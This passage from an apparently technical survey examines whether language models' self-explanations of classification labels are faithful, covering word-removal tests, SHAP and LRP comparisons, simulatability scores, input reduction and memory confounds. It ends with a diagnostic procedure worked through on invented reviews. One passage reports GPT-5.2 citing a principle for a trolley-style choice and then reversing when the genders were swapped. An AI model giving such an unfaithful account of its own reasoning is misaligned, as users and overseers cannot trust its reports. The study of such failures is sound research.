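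The fine-tuned models also differ from the ones people normally ask for explanations, because they had extra training in choosing labels, not in explaining them. The biographies are the closest match to normal use, and the results there are mixed. Input×Gradient beat the self-explanations of Mistral and Llama 2, but removing the words Llama 3 chose flipped more labels than removing those chosen by any technical method. With only about 100 biographies, Llama 3's rate of 36.9% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so its 8-point lead over Input×Gradient is not firm evidence either.

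The near-zero flip rates probably matter less for sentiment. ChatGPT labelled 85% to 88% of Huang and colleagues' sentences correctly when it also scored every word, which it could not have done by repeating one label. But checking whether the label changes when every word is masked takes only one more query per text. If the label does not change, that text provides no evidence about the explanation.

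### Human annotations and relevance propagation

Brandl and Eberle asked whether models name the words that people would name, and then whether those words matter to the model. For the first question they used SST sentences with human annotations in English, Danish and Italian. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which the model and the annotators made the same choice, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 85% of words and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5.

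Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on SST. The exceptions were Mistral, with 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian, and Gemma 3, with 0.33 in Danish. Both models had F1 scores of 0.94 or higher for the labels in those languages, so a model can classify reviews well and still name different words from those a reader would choose. Agreement with people does not show whether the model's words are less faithful.

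Agreement was lower on longer and harder texts. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 on news articles that might contain signs of forced labour, and from 0.12 to 0.24 on claims about climate change. Results from film reviews may therefore make self-explanations look better than they generally are.

For the second question, Brandl and Eberle masked words in SST sentences and in the news articles. They recorded the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the alternative to detect changes too small to flip a label. They compared the models' words with human annotations, Gradient×Input (another name for Input×Gradient) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network's layers and divides it among the input tokens.

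Removing the words the models selected reduced the gap fastest, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens, which is one or two tokens in an 18-token SST sentence. At this stage, the models' selections were at least as effective as the human annotations and more effective than LRP.

However, the models had supplied unranked lists. Brandl and Eberle ranked the words by trying them and masking first whichever lowered the gap most, so the ranking used the outcome of the test. When they masked the same words in random order, the steep early fall disappeared. The lists usually contained an influential word, but the models had not identified which one. Brandl and Eberle ranked the human annotations the same way, which makes that comparison fairer, though a longer list still gives the search more words to choose from.

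LRP had no such help, and it was also at a disadvantage because it often gave its highest scores to structural tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of the text. These tokens may well be important to the model's processing, but they are not part of the review, and no self-explanation would list them. Ranking only the words of the review would give a better comparison between LRP and a self-explanation.

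This partly reconciles the study with that of Fayyaz and colleagues. In both studies, the words that models named affected the models' output, at least when the models had no extra training for the task. Whether a technical method did better depended on the method, who ranked the words and which tokens were eligible.

### Sentences instead of words

Newer removal tests use longer texts, where removing one word would rarely matter. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) had models rate the quality of a teacher's feedback from 1 to 7 in 1,230 segments of mathematics lessons. Chat models named ten sentences as the most influential on the rating. For smaller models they had fine-tuned on the task, the researchers used SHAP to choose the sentences. They removed the ten sentences one at a time, then repeated the test with random sentences of similar length.

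| Model | Sentences chosen by | Fall in rating, chosen sentences | Fall in rating, random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.39 | −0.04 |

Each fall in rating in the table is the total over all ten removals, calculated by multiplying the published average per removal by ten. The largest is less than half a point on the seven-point scale. The figures may understate the importance of some sentences, because removing an example of poor feedback can raise the rating and cancel a fall caused by another removal.

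Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful than the chat models' choices. The table alone does not establish this, because SHAP was used to explain one group of models, while the chat models explained their own ratings. Removing the sentences Qwen3 chose for its own ratings had the largest effect of all. The researchers also swapped the explanations and found that removing sentences chosen by a chat model changed the fine-tuned models' ratings much less than removing those chosen by SHAP. This would be expected if the chat model was describing its own rating. Their stronger evidence is that removing the top SHAP sentence often greatly changed the chat models' ratings too.

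As in the ChatGPT study, the methods selected mostly different evidence. SHAP and the chat models each selected ten sentences per transcript, and on average only one or two were the same.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) contains a less favourable result for self-explanations. It tests generated text from WikiBio, a collection of biographies, by comparing two new outputs with the original one. The model writes the first from the selected sentences alone and the second from everything else. If $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are the similarities of these outputs to the original, the score is

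$$\text{Gap} = \mathcal{S} - \mathcal{C}.$$

On a measure of sentence similarity, self-explanations had negative gaps, meaning that the model's output was closer to the original when the sentences it had named were removed than when only those sentences were kept. A short selection makes a negative gap more likely because it leaves more information in the rest of the input. But sentences chosen by a separate surrogate model had positive gaps on the same measure, so a negative gap was not inevitable.

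These tests do not cover the leading models of late 2026. Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the newest models in the removal tests of classification and scoring, date from 2025. Bueno and colleagues also ran their local models compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Such compression probably changes the results only a little on average. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on free-text explanations and counterfactuals and found that faithfulness typically declined by no more than 3.9%, with larger effects in some cases.

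### Training a model to name influential words

Doi and colleagues tried to improve self-explanations as well as measure them. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an instruction-tuned Llama 2, to name the word with the highest occlusion value in each of about 50,000 tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset. They then tested the models on separate tweets, counting an explanation as faithful if redacting the named word flipped the label.

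| One-word explanation | Tulu-2 7B | Tulu-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.120 | 0.140 |
| After training on correct sentiment labels | 0.126 | 0.141 |
| After training on influential words | 0.300 | 0.255 |
| The influential words themselves, on 1,000 training tweets | 0.342 | 0.304 |

A flip rate of 0.300 is better than it looks, as a comparison with the last row shows. Occlusion's score there is close to the best any one-word explanation could reach, because no other choice of single words flips more labels. For roughly two-thirds of the tweets, no single word's removal changes the label.

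As a share of that limit, the 7B model's score rose from about 35% to 88%, and the 13B model's from 46% to 84%. These percentages are approximate because the limit comes from a different sample of tweets. The same adjustment is useful for ChatGPT's flip rates, where occlusion sets the limit. Removing the word ChatGPT ranked highest flipped 16 of a possible 18 labels when ChatGPT explained first, but 7 of a possible 14 when it predicted first.

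As a control, the models were also trained on correct labels. This raised the 7B model's accuracy on the tweets from 74% to 90% and the 13B model's from 71% to 90%, but hardly changed how faithfully their explanations identified the words the models had relied on.

An exception to these gains was the 7B model's score on AG News, a task of sorting headlines by topic, which fell from 0.248 to 0.199 after training on influential words. The 13B model's score on the same task rose from 0.185 to 0.281.

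### Learning the test

Doi and colleagues' experiment is circular. They chose the training words by redacting them and observing the model's prediction. They judged the trained model in almost the same way, so the training had taught it to predict the result of the test.

Training on word removal is acceptable if the aim is an explanation that predicts the effect of removing a word. A model that does this reliably gives useful information about its own behaviour, and the test tweets were not in the training data. But the model also learns any flaws in removal as a measure. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing even a comma can unexpectedly change a model's output. If a label flips because the model is fragile in this way, the model learns to name a word whose removal caused the flip, which may not be the word that led to the original label.

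The ten most common words in the trained 13B model's successful explanations of tweets include the negations "not", "no", "don't" and "can't". Redacting a negation can leave text with the opposite sentiment, so it is an efficient way to flip a label. The sentiment of "I can't enjoy this" depends on both "can't" and "enjoy", but an explanation that names "can't" would probably pass the test, while one that names "enjoy" would probably fail.

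The model might also have learned which words generally tend to flip labels, rather than anything about its own processing. Doi and colleagues respond by testing the model in settings it had not trained for. After training on word lists for tweets, the 13B model's flip rate rose by 0.072 on an inference task and by 0.044 on AG News. It also became better at writing redacted copies and counterfactuals for tweets. A counterfactual requires a whole edited sentence, so the model could not succeed by repeating the answer format it had learned.

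Doi and colleagues also examined which words the model chose. In successful explanations of news topics, the same model named "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" instead of negations and emotional words. In counterfactuals for tweets, it often used "happy" and "terrible", but not the negations that were common in its word lists. They take this as a sign that the model had not simply adopted a fixed habit that suits the test.

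The reply is only partial. A model could name "Google" in a technology headline by following a simple rule, such as choosing the word most typical of the label, and that rule would produce different words for different tasks. The other explanation styles also share the test's basic logic, since each succeeds when changing the text changes the label. Transfer to them makes memorised answers less likely, but it does not independently measure faithfulness. Transfer also did not occur everywhere, as models trained to write redacted copies or counterfactuals struggled to explain unfamiliar tasks.

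Training on single words still improved the lists that models gave when the prompt allowed any number of words. The flip rate rose from 0.216 to 0.451 for the 7B model and from 0.234 to 0.435 for the 13B model. Longer lists alone could cause such a rise, but the trained models also did better when Doi and colleagues compared lists of equal length, from one to five words.

A useful control would be to train the 7B model on the words that most influenced the 13B model. If this improved the 7B model's explanations as much as training on the words that most influenced the 7B model itself, the benefit would come from general knowledge of which words are influential. If training on the 13B model's influential words helped less, the 7B model would have learned something specific to itself.

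### Predicting answers instead of removing words

Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison using explanations from different models, though they did not train the models or remove any words. They used questions based on tables of data, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. One model answered each question and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer the same question with one or two details changed, first without the explanation and then with it.

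The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The absolute gains in accuracy ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

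A score of 100% is impossible if a model sometimes changes its answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would give an NSG of 77.8%. They measured 35.6%, so random variation does not explain most of the shortfall from 100%.

To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

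| Model family | NSG with self-explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, self-explanations helped the predictor more than explanations from other models did, and the differences were larger than the statistical uncertainty. But explanations from other models provided between 88% and 95% of the same benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasoning that any capable model could have supplied, and self-knowledge added a small amount.

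Some explanations also fail seriously in ways the average does not show. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five of their predictor models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 gave such an explanation when asked about a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

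NSG measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other complete, realistic questions, so it avoids the damaged text that word-removal tests produce. A model could do well by stating a general rule, such as "I give most weight to chest pain", without listing the parts of the input that determined one answer. Conversely, a list such as "superb, moving" could name exactly the words that a sentiment label depends on, yet be of little use for predicting the label of a review that contains neither word. Mayne and colleagues did not test sentiment classification, so their positive result does not contradict the low flip rates on film reviews and tweets.

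## Why a prediction can survive the removal of its key words

Most of ChatGPT's labels stayed the same when Huang and colleagues removed the word it had ranked highest. An unchanged label has at least five possible causes, so it does not by itself show that ChatGPT named the wrong word. The example reviews below are invented.

| Possible cause | Review | Words named | What keeps the label the same |
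|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation names the wrong words | "An utterly charming film about trains" | film, trains | "Charming", which determined the label, is still there |
| Other words express the same sentiment | "Funny, moving and beautifully acted" | moving | "Funny" and "beautifully" are enough |
| The model infers the missing word | "Two thumbs up from me" | up | "Two thumbs" makes "up" easy to guess |
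| The model recognises the film or the review | "Casablanca is a masterpiece" | masterpiece | The model knows the film's reputation |
| The model falls back on a default label | "This film was dull" | dull | The model answers "negative" when it finds no evidence |

Only the first cause is clearly a fault in the explanation. In the other examples, the word named by the explanation may well have determined the original label, and the model reached the same label in another way after the word was removed.

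ChatGPT still gave a sentiment score of 0.80 to "One of the , movies ." after every word of praise had been removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model probably guesses the missing words and treats the gaps as small typing errors, and that its training has aligned it with people, who habitually overlook such errors. They did not test either suggestion.

### Input reduction

The classic evidence that predictions can survive drastic cuts comes from earlier models. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word and recalculates the importance of the rest for as long as the prediction stays the same. The researchers also explored several removal orders at once to find even shorter texts.

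One experiment shortened inputs from SQuAD (questions about a paragraph), SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and VQA (questions about a picture). It removed words only from the question or the second sentence, and left the paragraph, first sentence or picture intact. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA.

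Feng and colleagues then gave the original and reduced texts to separate groups of people. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 |

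The models gave the same answers to the original and reduced versions because the procedure stops removing words before an answer changes. The experiment therefore shows how little text the models needed to keep their answers, not how often predictions survive word removal. When people chose between a reduced SQuAD question and a randomly shortened one of the same length, they preferred the reduced one only 53.70% of the time.

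Some of the reduced sentences still contained evidence about the label, however. People averaged 47% accuracy on them across the three SNLI labels, while someone guessing without reading the text would average 33%, whichever labels they favored.

Feng and colleagues attribute the results to models' overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data. Ordinary training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the right label on complete examples, but it doesn't teach the model to be unsure about text that fits no label. In one question-answering example, the model had to find where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, using a paragraph that described both teams' arrangements. The model treated "Broncos" as the least important word in the question. Removing it made it unclear which team the question was about, but the model's confidence hardly changed.

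To test the account, they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts. The objective was to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced text, $H$ is entropy (highest when all labels are equally likely) and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and people's score on these questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. Training on randomly shortened texts brought no such improvement. This supports the overconfidence account, although the models had practised on texts made by the same procedure that tested them.

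### How far overconfidence explains chat models

Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment classification on IMDB reviews, but give no figures. Reducing the text to one word is also less absurd in that task, since "superb" alone is good evidence for a positive label. Input reduction also differs from a word-removal test in that it removes the least important words rather than the most important ones. Still, in both methods, a confident label does not prove that the remaining text contains evidence for it.

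Later language models' outputs can also survive large cuts to the prompt. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) removed tokens from ordinary prompts for as long as the model's continuation stayed the same, deleting 61% of the tokens on average. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts containing worked examples and removed an average of 65.3% of the characters while preserving the content of the output. The share reached 87.3% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Much of the removed text may have been redundant, in which case the output should not have changed.

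Overconfidence explains ChatGPT's printed predictions less well. Its confidence fell to 0.50 when only "of the , movies ." was left, whereas the 2018 model was 91% confident about "did". Chat models can also abstain if the prompt allows it. Overconfidence is a more plausible explanation when a model states near-maximum confidence whatever the input, or when the prompt forbids abstention.

Chat models are also better at working out what is missing. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models multiple-choice questions with the question deleted. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer position, by up to 33 percentage points. The researchers then asked the models to guess the question and answer their own guess. For Llama 2 on science questions, they examined 43 answerable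 guesses that led to the right answer, and 42% of these had the same meaning as the original question.

Reasoning at length does not reliably make models better at answering multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of them when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the answer options. The written reasoning contained simple shortcuts as well as more legitimate strategies, such as ruling out implausible options.

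### Memory as a substitute for missing evidence

Recognition is especially likely with film reviews because people discuss well-known films so much online. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) asked three models questions about films, giving only the title and year. Gemini Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 answered between 38.8% and 40.7% of the questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. A film's reputation is a useful clue to what a reviewer thought of it, though individual reviewers may disagree with the general opinion.

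In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) studied when models use such knowledge. They wrote short texts about people who had either the names of 995 public figures or matched invented names, then asked models for attributes such as occupation. The models could answer that the text did not determine the attribute. Some texts contradicted the public figure's real attributes, while others did not mention those attributes.

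When the text contradicted a famous person's real occupation, none of the three models answered with the real one. When the text did not indicate an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's real occupation in 17.0% of cases, and never gave that occupation for the invented names. For example, it classified Sheryl Crow as an entertainer from a text about long walks and a vegetable garden. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never gave the real occupation when the text did not indicate one.

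A review with its opinion removed no longer contains the answer. A model could therefore label the full review without using memory, yet rely on memory to label the partial one. The wording of the prompt may make this more likely. When Wang and Song promised a bonus for every specific label, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate for occupations rose from 17.0% to 29.3%. Telling a model to give its best guess might have a similar effect on sentiment labels, though Wang and Song did not test sentiment.

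### The case against removal tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in a July 2026 position paper that existing faithfulness tests, including word removal, do not suit self-explanations. Their argument is that language models break three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had found in earlier research.

| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | Even one model can give different answers and explanations for the same input |
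| A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | Changes in spacing, capitals or punctuation can change the answer |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | A model may disregard the input and rely on its own knowledge |

The objections about unstable answers and sensitivity to small changes are weaker than they seem. Jacovi and Goldberg connect erasure tests only with the assumption about independent parts. A word-removal test compares a model's answers before and after the removal, so those answers must be reasonably stable, and repeated runs can measure their stability. Both problems mainly cause unexpected changes of label, so they can let a poor explanation pass, but they rarely explain why a label stays the same.

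The objection to independence does concern unchanged labels. If the named words $N$ and the remaining words $R$ contributed independently, the prediction would have the form

$$f(x) = b + g(N) + h(R),$$

and removing $N$ would lower it by $g(N)$ whatever the rest of the review contained. When either group is enough for a confident label, removing $N$ may lower it by almost nothing. But this was already true of older classifiers. In one SQuAD question that Feng and colleagues shortened, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after a single other word had gone. The failure of independence is a reason for caution with any model, not a special reason to give up testing chat models.

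Reliance on stored knowledge is a separate problem and is more serious for large language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that a model may still predict a sentiment after all the sentiment words are removed. They cite Fayyaz and colleagues among others, but that study tested no sentiment data, and its models' answers stayed the same because the models were biased towards one label. ChatGPT's score of 0.80 for "One of the , movies ." is a better example. Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend that researchers account for nondeterminism, prompt sensitivity and stored knowledge when they test faithfulness. This recommendation supports adding controls to removal tests more than it supports abandoning them.

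### When an unchanged label counts against an explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged prediction can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. If removing the words that an explanation identifies as important does not change the prediction, the prediction was not really based on those words.

This inference is sound when a model gives every text the same label, because then no word determines the label and any explanation that credits one is wrong. An unchanged label also counts against an explanation that is supposed to include every word that reveals the sentiment, such as Llama 2's list for the Ned Kelly review.

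Most explanations claim only that certain words were the most important. How much an unchanged label then counts against them depends on how often it would occur with a good explanation:

$$\text{strength of evidence} = \frac{P(\text{same label} \mid \text{wrong words})}{P(\text{same label} \mid \text{right words})}$$

Suppose an explanation is equally likely to be right or wrong about which words the model relied on, and removing the wrong words leaves the label unchanged 95% of the time. Removing the right words might leave it unchanged 60% of the time in long reviews full of praise, but only 10% of the time in short reviews with a single opinion word. An unchanged label would then raise the probability that the explanation is wrong from 50% to 61% in the long reviews and to 90% in the short ones.

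Real texts can be closer to the weaker case. For most of the tweets that Doi and colleagues studied, the label stayed the same whichever single word was removed.

### A diagnostic procedure

Balepur and colleagues used separate prompts to test whether memory, preferences for certain answers or guesses about the missing question explained their results. A similar approach works for word removal, with one control for each possible cause. The prompt and redaction marker should stay the same except when the model has to fill the gaps.

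1. **Wrong words.** Remove equally many random content words that the explanation did not name, and repeat with several sets. If this lowers the prediction as much as removing the named words, the explanation has not picked out anything special.
2. **The same sentiment elsewhere.** Keep only the named words. If they produce the original label by themselves but removing them does not change it, the review probably contains more than one sufficient reason for the label.
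3. **Inference.** Ask the model to fill the gaps. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) has a suitable prompt for predicting masked words from their context, but it asks for emotion words. A removal test should allow any word, or the request itself will suggest that an opinion is missing.
4. **Recognition.** Replace the film's title and the names of its actors and characters with invented ones, in both the full and the partial review.
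5. **A default label.** Send an empty review, with the further checks for default answers that forced guesses require.

Controlling for recognition needs the most care because names can affect a prediction in other ways. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) trained classifiers on reviews in which certain actors' names were paired with positive or negative labels, and used templates that consistently replace full names and later mentions by surname. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) replaced characters' names in questions about mock politeness with two sets of pseudonyms, which helps to show that a change does not come from one odd choice of names. Several models lost between 3.54 and 9.74 points on average, although the dialogue and plot remained.

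A model can also recognise a distinctive plot or a review it has memorised, even when the names are invented. *Learning Personalized Alignment for Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) counted a film as memorised if GPT-4 could name it from a synopsis, and this check is easy to run on a renamed review. To test for memory of the review itself, *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) gave GPT-4 the beginning of an IMDB review and asked for the rest word for word.

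### The procedure applied to one review

Suppose a model gives the invented review "Casablanca is a superb film, and Bogart gives a magnificent performance" a prediction of 0.95, where 1 is positive, and its explanation lists "superb" and "magnificent" as the key words. If removing both words lowers the prediction only to 0.85, the label is still positive.

| Control | What the model sees | Result |
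|---|---|---|
| Random words removed | The review without two of its five other content words, averaged over all ten pairs | 0.94 |
| Only the named words kept | "superb", "magnificent" and markers | 0.95 |
| Gaps filled | "Casablanca is a ___ film, and Bogart gives a ___ performance" | Praise in 19 of 20 runs |
| Invented names, full review | "Velmora is a superb film, and Dastrel gives a magnificent performance" | 0.95 |
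| Invented names, named words removed | "Velmora is a [REDACTED] film, and Dastrel gives a [REDACTED] performance" | 0.55 |
| Empty review | Nothing | 0.50 |

The explanation named the right words. Removing the words it named lowered the prediction by 0.10, compared with 0.01 for random words, and those words alone were enough for a positive label. The prediction also didn't survive because the model labels reviews positive by default, since an empty review gave only 0.50.

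When invented names replaced the real ones, removing the same two words lowered the prediction by 0.40 instead of 0.10. The label had survived mainly because the model associated the real names with a good film. The model probably used the same knowledge when it guessed "great" or "memorable" for the gaps. The experimenter could check this by asking it to fill the gaps in the review of Velmora.

A prediction may survive because the model infers the missing words or because other praise remains in the review. To help tell these causes apart, the experimenter can fill the gaps with neutral words, as in "a French film" and "a long performance", so that the model has no missing words to infer.

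| Pattern of results | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Removing random words has as much effect as removing the named ones, and the named words alone give about 0.50 | The explanation named the wrong words |
| The named words alone are enough, and the partial review stays near 0.85 with invented names and with neutral words in the gaps | Other words express the same sentiment |
| The partial review stays near 0.85 with invented names and the model fills the gaps with praise, but neutral words lower the prediction to about 0.50 | The model infers the missing words |
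| The partial review falls to about 0.50 with invented names | The model recognises the film |
| The empty review and other fragments without an opinion also give about 0.85 | The model falls back on a default label |

Several causes can operate at once, so a real result may fall between these patterns. For example, a prediction of 0.70 with invented names would suggest that the surviving confidence comes partly from recognition and partly from the remaining words.

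A model that recognises the film may have used the film's reputation from the start or only after the praise was removed. The experimenter can test this by reversing the opinion: "Casablanca is a dreadful film, and Bogart gives a clumsy performance." If the prediction stays near 0.85, the model is labelling the film instead of the review, and its explanation of the original label was wrong. If the prediction falls to 0.05, the reviewer's words can outweigh the film's reputation. The explanation is then credible even though it failed the removal test, but the reputation may still have contributed to the original label, because the original review agreed with it.
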